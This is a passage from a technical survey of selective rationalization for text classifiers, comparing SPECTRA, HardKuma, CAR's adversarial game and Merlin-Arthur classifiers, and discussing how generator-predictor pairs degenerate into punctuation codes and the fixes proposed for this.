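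Without the neighbour bonus, one can solve the problem by hand. The layer subtracts the same amount from every score and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, choosing the amount so that the gates fit the budget. With scores of 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 and a budget of 2, it subtracts 0.15, which gives gates of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Raising the second score to 1.0 changes the gates to 1, 0.80, 0.20 and 0. The second gate rises by the same amount as the third falls. The gates change smoothly with the scores, and computing them involves no random numbers.

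The example also shows that SPECTRA has the same weakness as HardKuma, in that its gates are not always binary. The budget was two words, but three words have non-zero gates. The budget limits the *sum* of the gates, so a reader who highlights every non-zero word can end up with more text than the budget suggests.

Guerreiro and Martins trained each method five times from different random starting points. They found that the sampling and Gumbel-softmax models tended to collapse into selecting everything or nothing, so for those models they fixed the length of the selection at test time and took either the top-scoring single words or the best unbroken stretch. They tuned HardKuma carefully and used its own test rule, which they found critical to its performance. Their comparison also includes sparsemax, a form of attention that can give words a weight of exactly zero. The overlap columns below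 are F1 scores against sentences people had marked, and every cell gives the mean, lowest and highest of the five runs.

| Method | Hotel reviews, label F1 | Hotel reviews, overlap | Beer reviews, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, top words | .66 (.62–.69) | .16 (.12–.30) | .19 (.13–.30) |
| Score function, one stretch | .62 (.34–.72) | .14 (.12–.15) | .35 (.18–.42) |
| Gumbel-softmax, top words | .83 (.73–.92) | .36 (.27–.48) | .27 (.14–.39) |
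| Gumbel-softmax, one stretch | .74 (.65–.84) | .36 (.29–.48) | .42 (.41–.42) |
| HardKuma | .90 (.88–.92) | .52 (.37–.57) | .37 (.00–.90) |
| Sparsemax attention | .89 (.87–.92) | .17 (.07–.31) | .48 (.41–.55) |
| SPECTRA | .91 (.90–.92) | .37 (.34–.40) | .61 (.56–.68) |

On the beer reviews, HardKuma's best run reached an overlap of .90, far above anything SPECTRA achieved, but its worst run scored zero because the trained model selected no words. Over the five runs, its average rationale ranged from 0 to 17% of the review. So the Lagrange multiplier does not reliably produce the requested length, at least not without tuning for each dataset. HardKuma can reach the high precision that Bastings and colleagues reported, but a single training run may fall far short of it. SPECTRA's advantage is that its worst run is close to its best.

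HardKuma and SPECTRA predicted labels almost equally well, with mean squared errors of .019 and .017 on the beer data. HardKuma's printed ranges on the AgNews and IMDB datasets do not contain their own means, so at least some of those figures must be misprints. Sparsemax predicts well but gives no control over how much text it selects. A related method that favours unbroken stretches kept anywhere from 14% to 100% of the text on the Stanford sentences.

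The smoother gradient of Gumbel-softmax did not reliably produce a better model here. Gumbel-softmax beat the score-function model on hotel reviews, but its mean score with top words was lower on the Stanford sentences (.70 against .76) and on AgNews (.78 against .92).

### What rationale papers use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have nevertheless moved towards Gumbel-softmax. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard two-network model as using it to sample the mask independently for each word, and mentions this choice only in one parenthesis. *Learn from A Rationalist* combines it with straight-through rounding, so the predictor receives a vector of zeros for every word the generator drops.

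The same paper controls length more directly than HardKuma does, by penalising the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target number. For a film review of 256 word pieces and a target of 10%, or 25.6 pieces, selecting 40 pieces gives a squared difference of about 207 and selecting 26 gives 0.16. A shortfall incurs the same penalty as an equal excess. In a footnote, the paper justifies the change on the grounds that the penalties of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues complicate control over length. This is a little unfair to HardKuma, whose multiplier was meant to solve that problem, but the empty rationales that Guerreiro and Martins found give the criticism some support.

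Work on medical data uses the same tools. *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) selects exactly $k$ pieces of a patient's record, using a hard choice in the forward pass and the gradient of a softmax in the backward pass. It first trains the predictor with all the evidence selected, then freezes it and trains only the selector, so the approximate gradient does not affect the predictor. *SMILE* (2026) uses soft choices. It draws $k$ Gumbel-softmax vectors, each of which puts most of its weight on one input element, and takes the largest value at each position. If two vectors favor the same element, fewer than $k$ elements receive high values.

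Jung and colleagues built both a soft and a hard selector, and they identify a mismatch between training and evaluation in the soft one. The soft gate keeps every tile of a slide in the input during training and gives the unselected ones less weight, whereas the evaluation reveals only a fixed number of tiles. The hard selector avoids this by selecting exactly $K$ tiles during both training and evaluation. The same mismatch affects any text model that trains on fractional mask values and then displays a list of words.

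*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* describes a recent text model that uses continuous mask values. It blends each word's vector with the vector of an empty padding symbol, so a value of 0.3 gives 30% word and 70% padding. The gradient is exact because the model draws nothing at random. The model predicts the label from the full text and uses the masked text only to train the rationale. It therefore doesn't guarantee that unmarked words had no effect on the prediction, so it doesn't need a hard mask to exclude them.

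*LycheeDecode* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses HardKuma to speed up large language models. It divides a model's attention heads, the units that look up earlier words in a text, into a few that search the whole text and others that reuse what those heads found. Each head gets one HardKuma gate, and a Lagrange multiplier holds the expected number of searching heads to a budget. Lin and colleagues call the variable "near-binary". After training, they make each head whose average gate exceeds 0.5 a searching head and every other head a reusing one, so no fractional values remain. With this division, the model generated text up to 2.7 times as fast on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

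## A game that finds evidence for each possible label

The models described so far return one selection per text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* that this is too little when a text has points on both sides. Their example is a positive Amazon review of headphones. The reviewer calls them "good, solid headphones" and finds that the ear cups block outside noise fairly well, but after about an hour "they start to get uncomfortable". If a model highlights all three remarks, a reader cannot tell which ones support the positive label and which count against it.

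The mixing comes from the training criterion. Lei and colleagues' generator keeps the words that make the label easiest to predict, within a length limit. In effect, it uses the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which favours the words that most reduce uncertainty about the label. "Solid" and "uncomfortable" both reduce that uncertainty, so both satisfy the criterion even though they support opposite labels.

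Chang and colleagues instead want a *class-wise rationale*: for each text and each possible label $t$, a selection $Z(t)$ that supports $t$. They call the selection factual if $t$ is the true label and counterfactual otherwise. A counterfactual rationale consists of words already in the text, unlike a contrastive edit, which changes the text until a classifier's output changes. For a beer with a positive rating for appearance, their model's factual rationale includes "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and the counterfactual one is "really light body like water". The second phrase is negative, but it comes from the reviewer's notes on how the beer feels in the mouth, not how it looks.

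### Three players for each label

Their method, Class-wise Adversarial Rationalization (CAR), sets up three players for each label. For the label "positive" they are:

- The *factual generator* reads positive reviews and selects words from them.
- The *counterfactual generator* reads negative reviews and selects words from them.
- The *discriminator* receives one selection, without the rest of the review, and outputs the probability that it came from the factual generator.

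Three more players do the same for "negative", with the two kinds of review swapped.

Write $g^f$ and $g^c$ for the two generators and $d$ for the discriminator. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise

$$-\,p(Y = t)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(g^f(X)) \mid Y = t\right] \;-\; p(Y \ne t)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - d(g^c(X))\right) \mid Y \ne t\right].$$

An output of 0.8 gives a loss of $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$ if the selection came from a positive review and $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$ if it came from a negative one.

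Both generators are trained to make the discriminator's output high. In the version Chang and colleagues trained, the factual generator maximises the average of $d(g^f(X))$ over positive reviews, and the counterfactual generator maximises the average of $d(g^c(X))$ over negative ones. Both must also keep their selections short and reasonably unbroken. The factual generator therefore cooperates with the discriminator, while the counterfactual generator competes with both.

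The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. But CAR's counterfactual generator can only delete words from a real negative review, and the method depends on this restriction.

### Why "great" pays and a comma does not

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the best strategies for a simplified setting. It treats a review as a bag of words, where each vocabulary word is either present or absent and order does not matter. It also assumes that words occur independently once the label is fixed, so finding "great" in a positive review does not change the chance of finding "crisp" in it. The generators also select each word independently.

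Suppose half the reviews are positive. "Great" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and a comma occurs in 90% of both. With balanced classes, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$d(z) = \frac{p^f(z)}{p^f(z) + p^c(z)},$$

where $p^f(z)$ is how often the factual generator produces the selection $z$, and $p^c(z)$ is how often the counterfactual generator does.

If the factual generator selects a comma wherever it finds one, a comma appears in 90% of its selections. The counterfactual generator can do the same with negative reviews. The discriminator then outputs $0.9/(0.9+0.9) = 0.5$ for a comma and $0.1/(0.1+0.1) = 0.5$ for an empty selection, so it can do no better than chance.

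If the factual generator selects "great" instead, the word appears in 40% of its selections. The counterfactual generator would have to select "great" equally often to match this, but only 10% of negative reviews contain it. The discriminator therefore outputs $0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 0.8$ when "great" appears and $0.6/(0.6+0.9) = 0.4$ when it does not. The discriminator's average output for the factual generator is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.56$, up from 0.5.

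The same arithmetic for two more invented words shows how the frequencies trade off:

| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | $d$ if present | $d$ if absent | Factual generator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| "good" | 70% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.521 |
| "great" | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.560 |
| "flawless" | 4% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.510 |

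Selecting "good" uses more of the length budget than selecting "great" and raises the average less. "Flawless" identifies the label with certainty but is too rare to raise the average much.

The first part of the theorem states the counterfactual generator's best reply in general. For each word, it copies the rate at which the factual generator shows that word, up to the rate at which the word occurs in the texts it has to work with:

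$$p^c_i = \min\left\{p^f_i,\; p(X_i = 1 \mid Y \ne t)\right\}.$$

The second part gives the factual generator's best strategy against such an opponent. Showing "great" in 10% of positive reviews gains nothing, because the counterfactual generator can match that rate. Showing it in 20%, 30% and 40% gives averages of 0.510, 0.531 and 0.560, so each increase adds more than the last. The factual generator therefore does better to use its budget on one word wherever it occurs than on two words half the time. With an extra convexity assumption, Chang and colleagues prove that the factual generator selects each word either always or never, with at most one exception.

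When there is no such exception, the chosen set of words $I$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim p(\cdot \mid t)}\left[h\left(\frac{p(X_I \mid t)}{p(X_I)}\right)\right]$$

within the length limit, among sets of words that occur more often with label $t$ than without it. If $h$ is the logarithm, this is the part of the mutual information that belongs to label $t$, and adding up these parts, weighted by how common each label is, gives the total that the MMI criterion maximises. CAR uses $h(x) = x$, which measures the same kind of difference between distributions on another scale. For "great", the ratio is $0.4/0.25 = 1.6$ if the word is present and $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$ if it is absent. The average is 1.12, twice the 0.56 found above.

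### What this means for punctuation codes

In degeneration, the generator and predictor learn a code, such as selecting a comma for negative reviews and a full stop for positive ones. In CAR's simplified setting, the counterfactual generator also selects commas from positive reviews, so a comma no longer indicates a negative review.

The example also shows that selecting commas does not by itself hurt the factual generator, because its average is 0.5 with or without them. In the proof, a generator can select words that occur equally often with both labels at any rate if the length limit is loose. It has to leave them out only when the limit is too tight to fit all the useful words.

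Chang and colleagues conclude from the simplified case that CAR will not degenerate. But their actual networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. They are bidirectional LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, so the choice at each word depends on the whole review, and the discriminator processes the selected words in order. Part of the argument still applies. The counterfactual generator can copy any pattern of commas the factual generator selects, if the pattern is equally common in negative reviews. But training has to produce a counterfactual generator that finds the pattern and a discriminator that responds when it does.

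Correlated words cause a deeper problem. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, criticise the theorem for assuming independent features and for letting the generators select features only one at a time, without context. They construct a set of fourteen pictures to show what can go wrong when features are correlated:

- Class A has six pictures with one fish each, all different, and one picture with six different fruits.
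- Class B has six pictures with one of those fruits each, and one picture with all six fish.

Each particular fish appears once in each class, so seeing it tells a viewer nothing about the class. Yet if a selector shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, a classifier can get twelve of the fourteen pictures right. This code also works against an adversary who tries to pass off a class B picture as class A, because the adversary needs a fish to show. The fish are spread across the class A pictures, but only one of the seven class B pictures has any.

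CAR's theorem does not cover this kind of bunching because it assumes independence. A code built on a single comma is unlikely to persist in practice, since nearly every review contains one. But even a perfect counterfactual generator might not eliminate a code built on many rarer words, each equally common in both classes but bunched differently.

### From six players to three networks

Chang and colleagues implement the six players with three networks: two generators and one discriminator. At the equilibrium of the theorem, the factual and counterfactual generators for a label look for the same words, so one network serves as both. It receives the review's true label as an extra input, attached to every word vector, which switches it between factual and counterfactual mode. Each mode keeps its own training objective. The discriminator serves both labels, with an extra input that identifies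 which label's generator produced the selection.

The generator selects words independently of one another, and Chang and colleagues train it with the straight-through estimator. To control length, they penalise the absolute difference between the share of words selected and a target share. They keep the 2016 model's penalty on broken-up selections. Every batch of reviews updates the discriminator, along with the "negative" generator on one batch and the "positive" generator on the next.

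The extra input is a problem after training because the true label of a new review is unknown. Chang and colleagues therefore run both generators in factual mode, so the "positive" generator processes the review as if it were positive and the "negative" generator as if it were negative. One of them always receives a review with the wrong label for its factual mode, which in training received only reviews with its own label. They again justify this by arguing that both modes select the same words at the equilibrium, and that the factual mode has had more training on those words. The equilibrium result assumes that words are independent, and the paper does not test whether the trained networks reach that equilibrium.

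To explain another classifier, Chang and colleagues suggest using that classifier's output as the label. The generators would then show which words in the text usually go with that output, but not how the classifier arrived at it.

Later papers disagree with Chang and colleagues over whether CAR needs the true label. The 2019 paper states that CAR does not use the true label to generate rationales. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), who built their own model on CAR in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, wrote that CAR's rationales were based on the true label. According to *FR* (2022), the extra label input may help such a model when it selects very little text. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. CAR returns two selections for each review, and only the one for the true label counts as factual. Anyone comparing factual rationales with human annotations therefore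 needs the true label to pick the right selection, even if the generators did not receive it. Lei and colleagues' model returns a single selection, so scoring it doesn't require this choice.

### No accuracy to report

CAR was not designed to predict a label. Its discriminator estimates which generator a selection came from, and the 2019 paper does not report, in the main text or the appendix, how well any part of the system predicts sentiment. One could predict the label by choosing whichever of a review's two selections gets the higher discriminator output, but Chang and colleagues do not try this. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) leaves the accuracy column empty for CAR and for the model by Huang and colleagues, on the grounds that both use the label to select the text.

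Huang and colleagues compare classification from rationales with classification from full reviews. On beer appearance, the F1 scores are 90.3 for rationales and 91.7 for full reviews, and on palate they are 81.4 and 80.5. But their generator always receives a label, either the true one or one predicted by a classifier given the full review. Its selection of words can reveal that label, so the scores are weak evidence that the words would be enough to classify the review without this signal.

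CAR selects words that typically go with each label but does not decide between the labels, so its rationales do not explain a decision. Lei and colleagues' model gives the reader both an output and the words that produced it.

### Agreement with annotations

Chang and colleagues compared CAR with Lei and colleagues' model and with a post hoc method. For the post hoc method, they trained a classifier on full reviews and froze it, then trained one generator per label to select the words that most raised that label's score. They trained these generators directly on the reviews used for evaluation.

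The Amazon data consists of book and electronics reviews with two or four stars, chosen because such reviews often mix praise and complaint. Some reviewers wrote under the headings "pros:" and "cons:". Chang and colleagues took up to 100 words after each heading as the correct evidence for the positive and negative labels, respectively. This provided annotations for both labels without annotators, but for only 100 book reviews and 312 electronics reviews.

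With about 20% of the text selected, CAR's factual rationales had an F1 score of 43.6 on books, against 39.8 for the post hoc method and 29.5 for Lei and colleagues' model. On electronics, the scores were 46.4, 38.8 and 31.3.

The post hoc method scored higher than CAR on counterfactual rationales, with 47.4 against 31.5 on books and 30.7 against 23.1 on electronics. Chang and colleagues attribute this to length, because they matched the methods only on the length of the factual rationales. On books, the post hoc method then selected 27.9% of the text for its counterfactual rationales, while CAR selected 15.2%. The figures support this explanation, since CAR had higher precision on both datasets (72.2 against 70.2 on books, 76.4 against 72.6 on electronics) and recovered slightly more of the annotated text for each percent of the text it selected.

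The beer and hotel datasets have annotations for the true label only. Here the target was 10% of the text, and the scores are again F1:

| Dataset and aspect | Lei and colleagues' model | Post hoc | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer, palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |
| Hotel, location | 48.6 | 31.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 39.1 | 30.3 | 41.1 |
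| Hotel, cleanliness | 33.0 | 23.3 | 33.9 |

CAR comes first in five of the six rows, but by at most four points. Each hotel test has only about 200 reviews. For every method, Chang and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best test score among those near the target length, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. They also don't report how much the scores vary across repeated runs, and Guerreiro and Martins later found wide differences between runs of similar models. Given these limits, a 0.9-point lead on cleanliness means little.

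The beer test set also has very few negative reviews. Of the 936 annotated reviews for appearance, 923 are positive, and the other two aspects are nearly as lopsided. The scores therefore mainly measure how well CAR finds evidence for the positive label.

The large exception is aroma, where CAR falls 17 points behind Lei and colleagues' model. Chang and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the annotators marked whole passages about aroma, which often contain both praise and criticism, so a model that selects only the praise misses part of the marked text. Second, when there is too little praise of aroma to fill the required length, CAR selects positive words about another aspect.

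Both reasons are plausible, and the second fits the drop in precision from 70.5 to 50.3. But Huang and colleagues' results suggest that unstable training also contributed. Their model adds two terms to CAR's game that make the predictor treat a rationale much as it treats the full text, and it scored 54.3 on the same aroma annotations. With both terms removed, which leaves essentially CAR, the aroma score was 50.0 at a selection rate of 13%, 36.8 at 16% and 52.2 at 24%, and mixed annotations do not explain the drop at 16%.

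Huang and colleagues also report that their model beats CAR on every aspect. On hotel cleanliness, they compare their model's score of 33.7 with a CAR score of 31.2. They attribute the CAR score to Chang and colleagues, whose own table has 33.9, which would put CAR ahead.

The baseline results for Lei and colleagues' model are also open to doubt. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the CAR paper, complained that they differed so much from the published ones. The model's precision on appearance was about 96% in the 2016 paper but is 72% in the CAR comparison. Chang and colleagues explain that they reduced the ratings to positive and negative, which makes the task harder. That may fully explain the difference, but without a result on the same task from both papers, readers can't check whether Chang and colleagues trained the older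 model well.

Another referee asked for a version of Lei and colleagues' model with a separate generator for each label but no adversary. According to the referee's final note, the authors expected such a model to degenerate, but the referee was not convinced. Without this comparison, the results do not separate the benefit of producing one rationale per label from that of the adversarial game.

### Guessing from the selected words alone

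Chang and colleagues also showed rationales to workers on Mechanical Turk, with all the other words blocked out. They used 100 reviews from each dataset, half of them positive. For Amazon reviews, the workers guessed the sentiment and were right for 91% of CAR's factual rationales on books and 88% on electronics, compared with 81% and 79% for Lei and colleagues' model.

A counterfactual rationale succeeds when it leads people to the wrong sentiment. CAR's rationales did so in 68% of cases on books and 63% on electronics, compared with 59% and 57% for the post hoc method. People therefore found CAR's shorter counterfactual rationales more persuasive, despite their lower F1 scores.

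For beer and hotels, the workers had to guess both the sentiment and the aspect, which random guessing would get right one time in six. The figures are percentages of successes:

| Dataset and aspect | Factual: Lei and colleagues' model | Factual: CAR | Counterfactual: post hoc | Counterfactual: CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 54 | 59 | 28 | 41 |
| Beer, aroma | 57 | 42 | 24 | 13 |
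| Beer, palate | 50 | 68 | 25 | 43 |
| Hotel, location | 66 | 74 | 34 | 41 |
| Hotel, service | 71 | 78 | 35 | 36 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 40 | 52 | 6 | 8 |

With 100 reviews per cell, the five-point difference on appearance could be due to chance, but the 18-point difference on palate is too large for that. A NeurIPS referee asked how much the workers agreed with each other, which the paper does not report. The chart in its main text gives higher counterfactual figures for beer, such as 58% for CAR on appearance, but these match the appendix's figures for guessing the aspect alone.

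CAR fails on aroma here too. On hotel cleanliness, almost no counterfactual rationale worked. Chang and colleagues explain that remarks about cleanliness are short and clear, so a review that praises the clean rooms rarely also complains about dirt. CAR still selected words, which led 62% of workers to the wrong sentiment, but only 13% recognised the aspect because the words often came from complaints about something else. The generator fills its length target whether or not the text contains real evidence for the label, and the highlighted words don't indicate when that evidence is missing.

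The instructions to the workers also include a warning that blocking can be deceptive, with the example "This is not bad", which reads as negative once "not" is hidden. A counterfactual rationale consisting of "is bad" would probably fool people by distorting the text, and it would count as a success even though the reviewer wrote nothing negative. The test therefore measures whether the selected words are persuasive, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

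### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Theorem 1 covers only perfect players. Wäldchen and colleagues set out to give a figure for imperfect ones. Their classifier has the same three roles as CAR, with names from a type of proof protocol in computer science. *Merlin* selects features that support the true class, *Morgana* selects features that suggest a wrong class, and *Arthur* outputs a class using only the selected features, without information about which of them selected the features. Arthur may also answer "Don't know" when the features are ambiguous.

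CAR has a separate generator for each label, but this system uses one Merlin, one Morgana and one Arthur for all the classes. Arthur outputs a class, so the system has a classification accuracy, which CAR does not.

Two error rates can be measured on test data. The *completeness* error $\epsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features. The *soundness* error $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana gets Arthur to name a wrong class, not counting "Don't know" as an error. Each is the rate for the class where that error is higher.

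Wäldchen and colleagues use these rates to bound the *precision* of Merlin's features. To compute precision directly, one would take the features that Merlin selects from an input, find all other inputs that contain the same features, and count how many belong to the same class. A particular fish in the picture example has a precision of 0.5, which is no better than chance. For two classes, their theorem guarantees an average precision of at least

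$$c - \frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{c + r\,\epsilon_s / B}, \qquad \text{where } c = 1 - \epsilon_c \text{ and } r = \kappa / \alpha.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The other two quantities, $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, are assumptions about the data and the players:

- The *asymmetric feature correlation* $\kappa$ measures how much more a set of features bunches together in one class than in the other. In the picture example it is 6.
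- The *relative success rate* $\alpha$ compares Morgana with Merlin. It considers inputs from the wrong class that contain a feature Merlin could have used, and asks how often Morgana manages to exploit one, relative to Merlin's own success rate.

If the classes are balanced and both error rates are 5%, the guarantee depends heavily on these two quantities:

| $\kappa$ | $\alpha$ | Guaranteed precision |
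|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

In the first row, Merlin's features carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1 bit. In the third row, the guarantee drops to 0.03 bits. The last row has no guarantee, since 0.44 is below chance. Arthur's measured error rates are the same in all four rows.

The theorem therefore assumes that features do not bunch too differently in the two classes and that Morgana is roughly as capable as Merlin. For small tables of data, trying every selection gives a perfect Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of census records with 14 entries, which have 3,432 possible selections of seven. A beer review of 145 words has about $8 \times 10^{14}$ selections of ten words, so Morgana has to be a trained network, and nobody can be sure that it finds what Merlin finds.

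Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm whether a given dataset has a small $\kappa$. They prove that $\kappa$ never exceeds the number of possible selections in one input, but for the beer review that is the same $8 \times 10^{14}$. They conjecture that finding a set of features that exploits a large $\kappa$ would be too hard for Merlin. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) supports the conjecture by relating this search to finding unusually dense parts of a network of connected points, a problem with no known efficient method. This makes accidental codes less likely, but it does not provide a value of $\kappa$ to use in the formula.

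The experiments used small datasets where precision can be checked. On pairs of handwritten digits, such as 2 against 4, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as expected if the assumptions hold. The guarantee was close to the measured value when Merlin selected many pixels but much too low when Merlin selected few, which makes it less useful for rationales, since they are supposed to be short.

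Wäldchen and colleagues tested what the adversary contributes using census records. They trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one entry per person, and penalised it for revealing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin learned a code, sending the education entry for men and the working hours entry for women, just as it could send a comma for one label and a full stop for the other. When training also required soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A larger penalty stopped it from doing so, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, and the classifier no longer discriminated by sex.

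For this test, Wäldchen and colleagues had removed the entries for marital status and family relationship. When they kept these entries, Merlin could use them to convey sex. Morgana cannot break this signal because the entries are correlated with sex in the data. The game therefore prevents the selector from inventing codes, but the selector can still use proxies that the data already contains.

In the most recent extension, *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) first convert an image into a list of concepts and let Merlin and Morgana select from that list, because games on individual pixels are hard to train for large images and their selections are hard to interpret. They state that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ cannot in general be estimated from data. Measuring precision directly is no easier, because the same selection must recur in many inputs, and ten-word selections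 from reviews seldom do. Turan and colleagues therefore report completeness and soundness, and treat the theorem as motivation for their method rather than as something they measure.

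## How joint training of generator and predictor goes wrong, and the repairs

Degeneration, in which the generator signals the label through a code, need not hurt accuracy. Suppose a generator keeps one comma from each beer review it classifies as negative and one full stop from each it classifies as positive. If it classifies 90% of reviews correctly, a predictor that learns the code will also be 90% accurate. But a reader cannot tell from the highlighted punctuation what the reviewer liked or disliked about the beer.

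The 2016 training objective does not discourage such a code. The prediction loss is low, and the length penalty is smaller for one comma than for a phrase that describes the beer, such as "pretty gross". The comma is also formally sufficient, because it alone yields the right label. It fails only on comprehensiveness. Every word about the beer remains in the unselected text, so a reader could name the label just as well from that text.

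*FR* reports an example from a negative review of a beer's aroma that contains the phrase "stale cereal grains dominate". The 2016 model selected only a hyphen but still output the correct label. According to the paper, an untrained generator happens to pick hyphens from negative reviews, the predictor fits itself to them, and the predictor's feedback then leads the generator to pick more.

The generator and predictor can also use ordinary words as a code. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues trained the 2016 model on passages about appearance alone, and it tended to select colours such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these passages open with a colour, so the two networks could use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier given the full passage, which suggests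 that the code did not work well on new reviews. The colours are more ambiguous evidence of a code than the hyphen, because drinkers may prefer the look of dark beers, which would make colour a real clue.

### A generator that guesses first, and an adversary for the leftovers

Yu and colleagues also wanted to fix a second weakness of the 2016 generator, which has to choose evidence without an explicit prediction of the label it is justifying. In their *introspective generator*, a classifier trained on full texts first predicts the label, and the generator then selects words using both the text and that prediction. This helps accuracy but also makes it easier for the generator to encode the label in its choice of words, since it now receives the predicted label as input.

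They therefore added a third network, the *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the words outside the rationale. Chang and colleagues' adversary counters codes by imitating them, whereas this one checks what the generator left behind. Write $L_p$ for the predictor's cross-entropy loss on the rationale and $L_c$ for the complement predictor's loss on the leftover words. Each predictor minimises its own loss. The generator minimises

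$$L_p + \lambda_g \max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0) + \text{penalties for length and breaks}.$$

The middle term is zero only when the leftover words predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least the margin $h$. The penalties apply only above set limits. With invented losses, $h = 0.5$ and $\lambda_g = 1$, the effect looks like this:

| Selection | $L_p$ | $L_c$ | Middle term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
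| One comma, as a code | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "pretty gross" | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The comma scores better on prediction loss alone, but the phrase does once the middle term is included, because removing the phrase leaves the complement predictor close to a coin toss, which has a loss of 0.69.

Yu and colleagues prove that a sufficient, comprehensive and compact selection minimises this objective. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a selection, and the generator still learns from the noisy score-function gradient. The objective also doesn't fully prevent codes. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* argues that adding useful words to the rationale doesn't remove noise from it, so a generator could select "pretty gross" and add a comma as a code.

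The experiments classified beer appearance into two classes. The first two columns below come from full reviews with 10% of the words selected, and the last two from the appearance passages alone, with about eight words selected. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy, passages | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 17.8 | 65.7 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
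| 2016 model | 86.1 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 model with adversary | 86.5 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 68.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective with adversary | 85.7 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

A classifier given the full text reached 87.6% accuracy on the reviews and 87.1% on the passages. The introspective generator without an adversary nearly matches both figures and would rank as the best model in the table by accuracy alone. But on the passages, the words it leaves out predict the label with 85.8% accuracy, higher than the words left out by a random selection. The generator therefore removed less evidence than a random selection would have, yet its predictor did almost as well with eight words as the classifier did with the full text. This is hard to explain unless the generator's choice of words signals the label to the predictor.

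Adding the adversary lowers leftover accuracy by 12 points and the predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points. With the original 2016 generator, the adversary changes leftover accuracy by only 1.4 points. A leftover accuracy of 73.6% is still far above the 51.3% reached with every word removed, so the rationales are more comprehensive than before but still leave out predictive words.

Yu and colleagues also showed two people the leftover words and asked them to guess the sentiment. They guessed correctly 63.5% of the time for the 2016 model and 58.0% for the full three-player model. They marked 43.5% of the 2016 model's texts as too uninformative to judge, compared with 54.0% of the three-player model's. On the AskUbuntu retrieval task, adding the adversary raised the 2016 model's score from 43.6 to 48.6, while full questions scored 51.6. The leftover words alone still scored 46.1, because technical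 questions contain too many useful words for a 20% selection to hold them all.

### When the generator does the classifying

Yu and colleagues note that any cooperative model can degenerate if its generator can guess the label. The generator processes the whole review and trains on the labels through the predictor's feedback, so it has the input and training signal it needs to classify. Jethani and colleagues (2021) and Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) argue more generally that a selector can do the classifying itself and leave the predictor to decode the result. These models are called faithful mainly because the predictor cannot see unselected words, but that does not prevent this problem, because the selector has already made the decision.

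One proposed check is to score the rationales with an evaluator trained separately from the generator. This evaluator hasn't learned any code that the generator and predictor developed during joint training, such as selecting a comma to indicate a class. If the model's own predictor is 90% accurate on the rationales and the evaluator is 50% accurate, the difference comes from signals that only the jointly trained predictor can use.

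The check needs an evaluator that can handle fragments, which can be hard to train. In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor for 300 epochs on random selections from beer reviews, then froze it and used it to train a generator. The model did not work at all. Only about 18% of the words in these reviews concern appearance, so most random selections were noise. The goal was to train a generator rather than audit one, but an evaluator trained on equally short random fragments would probably have the same trouble.

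Mixed reviews pose a different problem. Suppose the generator internally classifies a review as positive and selects "excellent retention", leaving out an equally strong complaint. A separate evaluator would also predict "positive" from that phrase, so the model passes that check. The phrase is real evidence, but the reader cannot see how the generator weighed the praise against the complaint.

### Interlocking

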